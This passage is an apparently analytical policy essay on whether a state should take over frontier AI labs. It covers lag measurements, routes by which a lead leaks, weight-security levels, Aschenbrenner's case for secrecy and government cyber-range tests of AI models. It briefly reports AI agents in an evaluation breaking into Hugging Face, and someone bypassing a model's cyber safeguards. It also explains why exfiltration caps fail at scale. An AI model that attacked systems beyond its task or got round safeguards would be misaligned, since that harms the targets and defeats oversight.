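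Kimi K3 illustrates why AISI warned against generalizing. It was 4.4 months behind on Epoch's general index. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then jointly tested it on cyber attacks. According to The Decoder, it beat GLM-5.2 and set a new best for open-weight models, but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. A government would have overestimated the cyber threat from Kimi K3 if it had relied on the general score.

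A short lag can also coincide with a wide gap in capability. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same point using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with an OpenAI model released only 3.4 months earlier, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60. A lag in months can't show how much such a gap matters, because that depends on what the extra ability is useful for.

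### How often the leader changes

The lag between open and closed models lumps the leading companies together, but a state that took over one company would also have to compete with the others. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score on the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none led for 100 days.

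The leading company changes less often than every seven weeks, because Epoch counts models and a company often beats its own record. OpenAI released four record-setting models in a row from December 2025 to April 2026.

The lead looks steadier when the record-setting models on Epoch AI's September list are grouped by developer. From March 2023 to June 2026, the top place moved between companies nine times, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The median lead lasted 84 days. OpenAI led for about six-sevenths of the period, and its longest lead after GPT-4's lasted seven months, from April to November 2025. Google led twice, each time for about three weeks or less.

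These counts depend on small differences in score. In the edition of the index that Epoch used for its study of GPT-4's lead, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. By September Epoch had updated the index, and Claude Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. Whether Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI in June 2026 therefore depends on the edition. Epoch does not test whether these changes of leader are statistically significant, and it notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it did.

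For a state considering a takeover, the distance to the runner-up matters more than the exact date the lead changed hands. In the data to 1 September 2026, OpenAI's best model was less than one point behind Anthropic's, or about three weeks at 14 points a year. If Washington had seized only Anthropic that summer, OpenAI would still have had a nearly equal model, and foreign spies shut out of Anthropic could have tried OpenAI. If Washington had seized every American developer, Kimi K3 would still have been about 5 points behind, or four to five months, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max about 6. Kimi K3 was level with Google's best model at the time.

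Seizing one company therefore gives the state a lead of weeks, unless the state also controls or helps guard the other leading companies. Seizing all of them would give it a lead over China of months at best, and only if the seized laboratories kept improving at their old pace.

### Errors in the measure and how to spot them

All of these lags are measured from public releases. A developer may use a finished model for months before releasing it, or never release it, and Epoch AI says this probably makes its estimate too short. If a company uses a model internally for three months and a follower matches it six months after release, the public lag is six months and the real one is nine. Epoch's database lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased and without a score.

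Outsiders can look for signs that a developer has held back a model, such as a new release that beats the old record by much more than the usual trend, or a government institute's report on a model nobody can yet buy. A state can do better by asking the developer when it finished training. The state also needs to allow for delayed releases by rivals, since a Chinese company can hold models back.

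Comparing only with open-weight models also causes an error because it leaves out foreign models that are sold but closed. In May 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, which customers could use but not download. It scored 153.6, while the best open-weight model had 151.0. Counting from the day of that release, the best Chinese model lagged by a little over five months and the best open-weight model by six. A government that worries about China should measure the lag of the best Chinese model, open or closed.

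Public benchmarks can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. A developer can train a model on material that resembles well-known benchmarks, which raises its score by more than its ability. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and thinks it plausible that their developers tune them harder to public tests. That would make the true lag longer than the measured one. The telltale sign is a drop in the follower's rank when testers use private questions or ones written after the model came out.

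Such a drop can have an innocent cause. Testers who keep their questions secret may not want to send them to a Chinese company, so they use a copy of the model that another firm runs. If that firm has set it up badly, the model looks worse than it is. Running the same public test on both services would show whether this had happened.

Models with equal scores can also differ greatly in cost. In AISI's comparison, the followers were cheaper. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore do far more with the weaker model on tasks it could manage.

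These are advertised prices, which can include a large profit or be below the provider's cost. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. In other cases the follower may need more computing power for the same result, or may not have enough chips to serve many users. Moonshot AI's pause in new subscriptions after the launch of Kimi K3 was a sign of such a shortage. A comparison of two models should therefore include how much computing power each uses per solved task and how many copies the rival can run at once.

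The opposite problem arises when a small user wants a model that runs at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the best models within a year or less. The lag may therefore be longer for a hobbyist or a small criminal group than for a state with a data centre, and a single figure describes neither well.

Past lags may also be a poor guide to models that a developer sells only to selected customers. Nearly all the leaders in Epoch's index were on sale to the public, so competitors could copy them through distillation. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen partners, which may make it harder to match. If Mythos Preview followed the pattern that AISI measured, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would appear between August and November 2026. In mid-October, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, so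 it is unclear whether it had caught up with Mythos Preview or only with the models just before it.

If keeping a model from the public protects its lead, followers will still match public models within the usual four to seven months but won't match the restricted one, and its lead will grow by a month every month. If an open-weight model matches the restricted one within the usual time, the restriction will not have extended its lead.

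## How a lead leaks and what it costs to stop each leak

Keeping a model from the public blocks only some of the routes rivals can use to catch up. A rival can steal the weights, train its own model on the leader's answers, hire the leader's staff, read its papers, download any weights the leader gives away, or work out the same methods independently. The leader can block some of these routes fairly cheaply and others only by turning customers away, but it can't block independent discovery.

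### Theft of weights

A thief with stolen weights can run the model without the owner's safeguards or monitoring. By the count in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a frontier model's weights had leaked for good only once, or perhaps twice, as far as the public knew. Meta's model leaked in 2023 and the French company Mistral's in early 2024, and nobody has publicly tied either leak to a foreign state.

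*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that adversaries who steal weights could "erase potentially years of technological advantage". Years seems too long for China, because a thief can't gain more time than it was behind, and the best Chinese developers have been about half a year behind on public models. A theft would save them those months once. They would gain more if the leader had a much stronger unreleased model. A criminal group could not train a frontier model at all, but it can usually download an open-weight model of similar ability some months later.

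RAND sorted defences against theft into five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
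| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from laboratories, the security industry and government to work out which measures each level needs. At SL3 a company lets few employees near the weights, gives them software that makes copying hard, and has two independent layers of security. SL4 needs four layers, plus hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 needs eight layers, and nobody gets unsupervised access to the weights, which stay on a network with no outside connection unless the company is using them to serve customers. The company also has to make its own hardware and software or buy them from an extremely reliable source.

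RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Off-the-shelf products can't protect an internet-connected system from a determined state, so somebody has to develop better ones. The strongest intelligence agencies may also be years ahead of public knowledge and know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. Staff are another weakness, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, leaves open whether a company's own vetting can ever be good enough to keep out a foreign agent.

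The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would hold off every attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The view that companies need state help is therefore an informed judgement that nobody has properly tested.

In 2026, frontier laboratories appear to be at roughly SL3, the middle of the scale, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Anthropic's policy fits that estimate. Its security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers criminals, corporate spies, employees and broad state hacking campaigns, but not state attacks that use novel methods. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026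 policy, reports that Anthropic kept its existing standard and named SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. The task force behind the draft SL5 standard wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

Even if private companies can't protect their model weights alone, a government can help them without seizing them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. A separate RAND study describes a scheme in which the government enforces security standards on developers of high-risk models, and IFP, a think tank, has proposed a national programme to reach SL5.

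SL5 would limit customer access and hinder research. The draft standard's isolated network is for training, research and internal use, and has no connection to outside customers. Every system that handles the weights directly has to be in one building, or in several such buildings that exchange large amounts of data on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues say this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. RAND thought serving customers at SL5 would first require research on special hardware.

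A limit on outgoing data becomes harder to use as the number of customers grows. The server in the earlier example answers 100 people at once. If each receives 20 tokens a second at four bytes a token, the server sends out 8 kilobytes a second and would need about two years to send a 500-gigabyte file of weights. A cap just above that rate would stop a thief who controlled one server. But the 10,000 servers that a million users need would together send out 500 gigabytes of ordinary answers in under two hours, so a cap on the company's total traffic would barely slow a thief down. A laboratory with 500 researchers and no customers could cap its total at 40 kilobytes a second, and the same file would take nearly five months. RAND reports a heated debate among its experts about whether such limits work and how much they harm legitimate use.

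### Distillation through paid access

Competitors can train their own models on the answers a company sells from its model, which is called distillation. This saves them from finding out by trial and error what a good answer looks like. A competitor can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts, then train on the grades. It still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start with.

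In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly wanted help with coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through technical records, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same behaviour. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

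Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. In the same post, it argued that China's progress does not prove the controls have failed, because that progress depends in significant part on distillation. It did not measure how much the three companies' models had improved. Distillation is also a normal way for laboratories to make cheaper versions of their own models, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where "industry standard practice" begins.

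The counts alone don't show how much the Chinese companies gained. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, the 16.5 million answers would contain 33 billion tokens, or about 130 gigabytes of text. RAND cites a rumour that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on more than 10 terabytes, so the copied answers would come to about 1 per cent of that. They can't be the source of most of what these models learned, but they could still have been very useful as examples of skilled work, which are much scarcer than ordinary text. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $800,000, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. A researcher could measure the gain by training the same model with and without the copied answers.

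The seller can reduce distillation by checking who its customers are, limiting how much each may use and showing less of the model's reasoning. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most, so genuine students and founders now face the same checks. Anthropic also refuses to sell in China, but resellers get round the ban, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A government could prosecute resellers or help companies share information about them. Even if it owned the laboratory, it would still have to choose between selling the model's answers and preventing their use as training material.

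### Staff who change employer

An employee who joins a competitor can remember a training method, though not a trillion parameters. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, that some of the most valuable ideas are short. Experts at their workshop said that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through a casual conversation at a party.

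Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how such methods might escape. The experts were most worried about people, including employees who talk carelessly and staff bribed or planted by a foreign agency. They thought even an amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as a former employee who still has access or is willing to talk. These answers don't show how many methods have actually escaped this way.

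A method can be worth more than a stolen model, because a rival with the means to use it can apply it to every model it trains afterwards.

Contracts offer limited protection because California, where several leading laboratories have their headquarters, does not enforce most noncompete clauses. Companies can also divide research into compartments so that anyone who leaves knows only part of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that protection against the most capable states might require researchers to work only at approved sites, possibly live there, and accept limits on travel. Nobody would work in more than one of the most secret compartments. A state could add security clearances and criminal penalties, but these might lead more researchers to resign.

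Compartments slow research, because people often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. If security cuts a laboratory's speed by a fraction s while its rival continues at the old pace, then

months of lead lost per year = 12 × s

A laboratory that slows down by 20 per cent loses 2.4 months of lead every year. Its security measures have to prevent leaks that would lose it more than that, or it would be further ahead without them. The experts generally accepted that strict measures protect secrets and cost a lot, but disagreed about whether they were worth it.

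### Published research

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, and researchers from several organisations described how to train a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. The second method later made chatbots much more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival who had stolen it before publication could have improved every language model it trained. Once it was published, anyone with enough chips could do the same.

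Their figures allow a rough estimate of what secrecy about methods is worth. Better methods have roughly tripled the effect of a given amount of computing power each year, and developers have used about five times as much computing power each year. Together, effective computing power has grown about fifteenfold a year. Suppose a follower has as many chips as the leader but uses methods that are a year old. It then has a third of the leader's effective computing power, a point that the leader passed t months earlier:

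t = 12 × ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 4.9

Keeping methods completely secret for a year would therefore be worth about five months. This estimate is generous, because rivals discover some methods themselves and learn others from former employees. The tripling figure covers language models only up to 2023, and the pace may have changed since.

A developer can stop publishing, and a government can review papers before they appear. Both would make it harder to hire researchers who care about their scientific reputation and would keep outside scientists from improving on the work. Chinese laboratories also publish detailed papers, and Washington can't stop them. Products reveal some methods too. Once customers could buy models that reason through a problem before answering, every competitor knew that the approach worked.

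### Deliberate release of weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives away only what its model can do beyond the best free one. Suppose free models are six months behind the leader. The leader would give away the whole six months by releasing its newest model, but almost nothing by releasing a model that was the best in the world a year ago, because better models are already free. A government that wants to protect the lead could therefore let companies publish older models.

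A developer can stop its lead from leaking through published model weights by not publishing them. This hurts organisations that want to run a model on their own machines, such as a hospital with confidential records, and firms that want to modify one. Many of them would probably turn to a Chinese open-weight model, which the American government can't withdraw.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, describes compromises between publishing everything and publishing nothing, including staged release, in which a developer publishes more over time, and structured access, in which, for example, only vetted researchers get the weights. Structured access is risky because the weights can leak. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the files were on the internet about a week later.

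### Independent rediscovery

GCHQ's method of public-key cryptography lost its value when Diffie and Hellman discovered it independently. AI laboratories are even more likely to lose a lead this way, because several large teams work on the same problems from the same published research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years.

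Progress elsewhere also makes old achievements cheaper to repeat. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $63 million in two years. Neither a company nor a state can stop foreign researchers from thinking of the same ideas. Export controls on chips can make it more expensive for them to test those ideas, but chipmakers lose sales.

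### When closing a leak is worth it

All these routes are open at the same time, so a rival catches up by the fastest one. The following figures are invented, but they illustrate what happens as a developer closes one route after another:

| Routes the developer has closed | Months until the rival catches up |
|---|---|
| None | 1, by theft |
| Theft | 5, by training its own model with the help of distillation |
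| Theft and distillation | 7, by training its own model with leaked and published methods |
| Theft, distillation, staff leaks and publication | 9, by rediscovery |

In this example, protection against theft adds four months to the lead. A company can probably provide that protection, up to about SL4, while still selling answers to the public. Stopping distillation would add two more months, but the company would have to turn away many customers. Closing the staff and publication routes would add another two, but if the necessary secrecy slowed research by 20 per cent, the company would lose 2.4 months of progress in a year, more than the two it gained. Whatever the company did, its lead could not exceed nine months.

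The order in which a developer closes these leaks also matters. Shutting out customers to prevent distillation gains it nothing while its weights are still easy to steal, because a thief would have the model after one month anyway. It would also exclude firms that would have built the model into their work. Any lead time gained by closing the distillation route therefore comes with slower diffusion, and this would also be true if a state owned the developer.

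How much a developer loses by moving its best model onto an isolated network depends on where the model's value comes from. Thiergart and colleagues expect a growing share of that value to come from automated research inside the laboratory, and less from customers. They cite company forecasts, including OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If they are right, a developer could isolate its best model without giving up much.

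Some developers may already be holding models back to avoid helping others advance. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own risk assessment, speculates that Anthropic may have kept one model internal partly for this reason. Since no outside firm can use such a model, any money it saves or earns has to come from Anthropic's own research.

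## What a lead is worth when it is kept secret

A developer that moves its best model onto an isolated network gives up the sales it could have made. A state that seized the developer and did the same would also deny the economy the model's benefits. To justify this, secret use must be worth more than these losses. Aschenbrenner argues that it will be worth far more. Government testers have since produced the best evidence on his claim by letting AI models attack simulated computer networks.

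### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI systems much smarter than humans. He expects them soon after AGI, because a model that can do an AI researcher's work could speed up its own improvement, a process he calls an intelligence explosion. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers inventing day and night, so that a century of military progress takes less than a decade.

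Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

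His comparison comes down to a multiplication:

years of military lead = speed-up × lead time in years

If a century of progress takes ten years, progress is 10 times faster than normal, and a lead of two to three years is worth the 20 to 30 years that the coalition had. The half-year by which the best Chinese models have trailed on public tests would be worth five years. For six months to be worth 20 years, military research would have to run 40 times faster than normal. Aschenbrenner allows for something like this, writing that in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The argument for seizure depends on this faster version of his forecast, because it requires a lead of months to be decisive.

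A state also has to turn the lead into weapons before its rival catches up. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to shorten that step, though he concedes that frictions could slow it. A few months' lead is most useful for software weapons, because they don't require building a factory first.

He also thinks superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could fire them, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers and much better missile defence. This is harder to believe, because an attacker who misses one submarine may lose several cities. If the rival had ten submarines at sea, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one would have only about a 60 per cent chance of sinking them all.

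*Lock Down the Labs*, a third chapter, lists weights and methods as the two things to guard. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 would do China little good. He feared the theft of a model that could do AI research, since China could then start its own intelligence explosion even if it had been far behind. He considered protecting methods more urgent, because laboratories were already working out the techniques that AGI would need. He thought China could make adequate chips and outbuild the United States in power stations, which would leave better methods as the main American advantage.

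He estimated that these methods could have the same effect as 10 to 100 times as much computing power. If effective computing power grows fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier estimate of what secrecy is worth, the methods would give a lead of about 10 to 20 months.

Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that secrecy slows research. A laboratory that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown loses ground to its American competitors, so none has much reason to go first. But if they all slowed down by 10 per cent, the country would still be ahead, whereas leaks could erase its whole lead. On this view, a government has to impose the security that no company would choose on its own.

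In *Situational Awareness* he gives further reasons for state control. He does not want a company's chief executive to command the most powerful weapon in the world, and he doubts that competing companies would pause when a model looked unsafe. He also wants the United States to use its lead to stop other countries from building superintelligence. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. By 2027 or 2028, he thought, the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, with superintelligence following by 2030.

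### The forecast in December 2026

He thought that an AI "autonomously hacking critical systems" might be among the first frightening demonstrations, and something close to this has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research non-profit, investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories then signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", and that developers agreed at the White House to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories.

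The merger, the trillions and the secure site have not come about. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the United States is not close to formal nationalization but that soft nationalization is already under way. Some people outside government want a takeover. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence after Meta's AI chief warned in November that superintelligence was arriving. Such a ban would also rule out a government project to build it.

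Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it may still come true. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that grades his predictions, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. It notes that commercial deals and looser export controls do not fit the security response he expected.

His prediction that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months reached its deadline in June 2026, and it is hard to tell whether he was right. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but the measured lag has been four to seven months. Theft could explain that, but so could distillation, published research and good Chinese engineers. The short lag is consistent with the secrets having leaked, as he predicted, or never having been worth much, as his critics would argue.

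### How well AI models break into networks

AISI's simulated company network, the one with the 32-step attack, is called The Last Ones. No model had finished the attack before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, it finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. Later tests went further:

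| Simulated network | Model | Runs finished | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
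| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run.

The Last Ones is an easy target. It has no defenders, the model starts with access to the network, and nothing happens if it sets off an alarm. An attacker on such a network can keep trying, so three successes in ten are enough. If the attempts are independent, eight of them give a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. A company with a security team might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out.

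Zero Energy is harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started without login details and had to take control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave them only this objective. They worked out new techniques and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

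The test conditions still favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security staff were watching, and some Windows protections were off. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The article adds that AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

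These results support part of Aschenbrenner's argument. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and its successors always did. On such a task, being one generation behind means having no capability, even if the gap on a general index is a few points. A state that had GPT-6 Astra while its rival had only GPT-5.6 Sol could have entered networks that the rival could not. At $429 a run, a thousand attempts would have cost $429,000. But this is a long way from the decisive advantage he describes. AISI has not shown that any of these models can beat a competent security team, let alone disable an army.

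### Who gets the model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not sell it to the general public. It gave access to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, and later expanded the group to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The public got Fable 5, a version of the later Mythos 5 with restrictions on cyber work. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra more widely, with safeguards that block advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

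Both companies could therefore sell the general model and hold back its most dangerous use, as long as nobody bypassed the safeguards. In June 2026 the US government believed someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Infostart's *Lecsapott a veszélyesnek ítélt AI az amerikai kormányzati rendszer gyenge pontjaira* (2026), a Hungarian report, says the White House demanded that Anthropic shut out foreign users, and the model went offline worldwide until about the start of July. Anthropic disputed that the problem justified such broad restrictions.

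The Cairo Review argues that a company which calls its own model too dangerous for general release has already conceded the main premise of state control. Such a company does concede that somebody must decide who uses the model, but a private company can make that decision, as Anthropic did. A state takeover would improve on this only if the state chose the users better or guarded the weights better.

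The US National Security Agency is one of the reported users of Mythos. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, says that the agency uses the model for offensive operations and could use it to break into networks in China or Iran. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers reportedly work there to adapt it, though it is unclear whether they take part in live operations. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* reports that other institutions got the same model to build defences. These are all press reports, and outsiders can't tell how much the model has added to what the agency could already do. But the agency got it while Anthropic was still a private company and in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

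### Why a secret flaw loses its value

Many attacks use a software flaw that the maker does not know about. Whoever finds one can use it until somebody else discovers it and the maker issues a fix. Each use may let the victim work out how the attacker got in. Aschenbrenner cites an average of seven years before anyone else detects the flaws that state hackers hold.

If the chance of discovery is the same every month, the share of a stockpile that is still secret after t months is

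share = e^(−t/m)

where m is the average number of months a flaw stays secret. With seven years, m is 84, and 87 of 100 flaws are still secret after a year. Now suppose that a strong model is on sale to everyone and other people find flaws ten times as fast. The factor of ten is invented. Then m is 8.4, and only 24 are left after a year. If the state has the model to itself for six months before followers get an equal one, 46 are left. The real loss would probably be faster, because two equally good models searching the same program are likely to find many of the same flaws.

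A state that keeps a flaw secret also leaves its own citizens exposed. The NSA knew for years of a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and a month later attackers used that tool in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

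The same AI model can find software flaws for attackers or defenders. Infostart, relaying Reuters, reports that CISA, the US cyber defence agency, has been searching government code with Mythos and, according to two sources, has found numerous vulnerabilities. An American official said the model also found flaws in classified US systems during a test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). A government can quietly fix software that only it uses. But for Windows or any other common program, the maker has to issue the fix, and Chinese ministries then get it too. So for each flaw in shared software, the state has to choose between using it to attack its rival and protecting its own hospitals and power companies.

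Wide access to the model helps defenders most when they can act quickly. A software company can search its own code before attackers do and send one fix to every customer. But customers who don't install the fix remain vulnerable, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. Haigh therefore tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days.

Restricted release gives selected defenders a head start. If open-weight models reach the same cyber ability four to seven months later, the partners have roughly that long to find and fix flaws before ordinary criminals can search for them with an equal model. With 150 partners instead of ten, defenders can fix more software in that time, but access might also leak from more places. A larger group also fixes more of the flaws that an intelligence agency has stockpiled for its own attacks. An agency that cared only about attack would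 want Anthropic to keep the group small, while one that cared about the country's networks would want it to grow.

### Buying the model and keeping the rest secret

Aschenbrenner's critics can accept his premises about spending, capability and military importance and still reject his conclusion. Armies depend on steel, explosives, computers and electricity, but none of these led to a Manhattan Project. Governments buy them and keep only the last few steps of weapon-making secret. A foreign engineer who knows how electricity and jet engines work still can't build a B-2 bomber. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state directly oversees so much of their production.

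On this view, an intelligence agency can buy the same general model as everyone else. It keeps secret its own data, its target list, the flaws it has found and the software connecting the model to its tools. Agencies have long experience of protecting such things and don't need to enlist a whole industry to do it.

How well this works depends on how much an agency has to add to a model to make it useful. Aschenbrenner's own figures from 2024 suggested that it was a lot. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent of the tasks on a software engineering test, while Devin, a product with extra software around the model, solved 14 to 23 per cent. Most of the ability came from the additions, which a company could keep to itself. But a few engineers could build good additions in months, and a rival could do the same. An agency's lasting advantage would therefore lie more in its data and its knowledge of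 targets than in its software.

The NSA's reported use of Mythos is close to this arrangement. The agency adapts a company's model with the company's help, and the company sells versions of it to others. The state gets the capability without running a laboratory.

### When buying is not enough

The reply weakens as the general model needs less help. In Zero Energy, the models had an objective and no secret additions, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. For that task, the general model without its safeguards already provides most of the weapon's capability, and an agency's secrets would add little beyond the choice of target. An agency can test this by giving the plain model and its own adapted version the same tasks. If the plain model does almost as well, the state should worry more about who else can get it. The state still doesn't have to own the developer, because restricting who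 may use the model without safeguards and protecting the weights well would cover the same risk, as long as the company could enforce both.

A supplier can also refuse a government, as Anthropic did when it would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review predicts that officials facing a refusal will turn to legal tools such as export controls, classification or powers to give government orders priority before they consider a takeover. The leading American companies have usually been weeks apart, so a government that one of them turns away can go to another. A refusal would be a serious problem if one company were far ahead, or if all of them agreed on the same limits.

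A government can't buy a model it doesn't know about. If a laboratory used a powerful model only for its own research, the most valuable product would be the next model, and no agency would be adding the final secret steps. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest here, because superintelligence, unlike electricity, would invent better weapons. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, which argues that states will want control, makes the related point that if an AGI could rapidly improve itself, the first country to have one might keep its advantage permanently. But the essay also describes gentler methods than nationalization. Officials could visit each leading laboratory, ask to follow its progress and mention the export laws that already cover military technology. They would have to start before the laboratory had such a model, because a company already months into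 an intelligence explosion might have little reason to tell them.

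## What a lead is worth when firms across the economy use it

A state that leaves its AI developers in private hands may give up a secret weapon, but firms, hospitals and offices across the country can then use what the developers sell. Weighing the two requires a theory of how a new technology makes one country more powerful than another. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) offers one that supports the diffusion argument.

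### Leading sectors and general-purpose technologies

Before Ding, most scholars who studied the question looked at leading sectors, meaning new industries that grow very fast, like cotton textiles in the 1780s or chemicals in the 1880s. In their account, a country invents something first, gains a near-monopoly in the industry that grows out of it and turns the profits into power. The benefit comes early and lasts only while the industry is excludable, so that other countries can't enter it.

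Ding thinks that the most important technologies can't be held in this way. His argument has five steps:

1. The technologies most likely to change which country leads are general-purpose ones, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer.
2. Industries have taken decades to reorganise around each of them.
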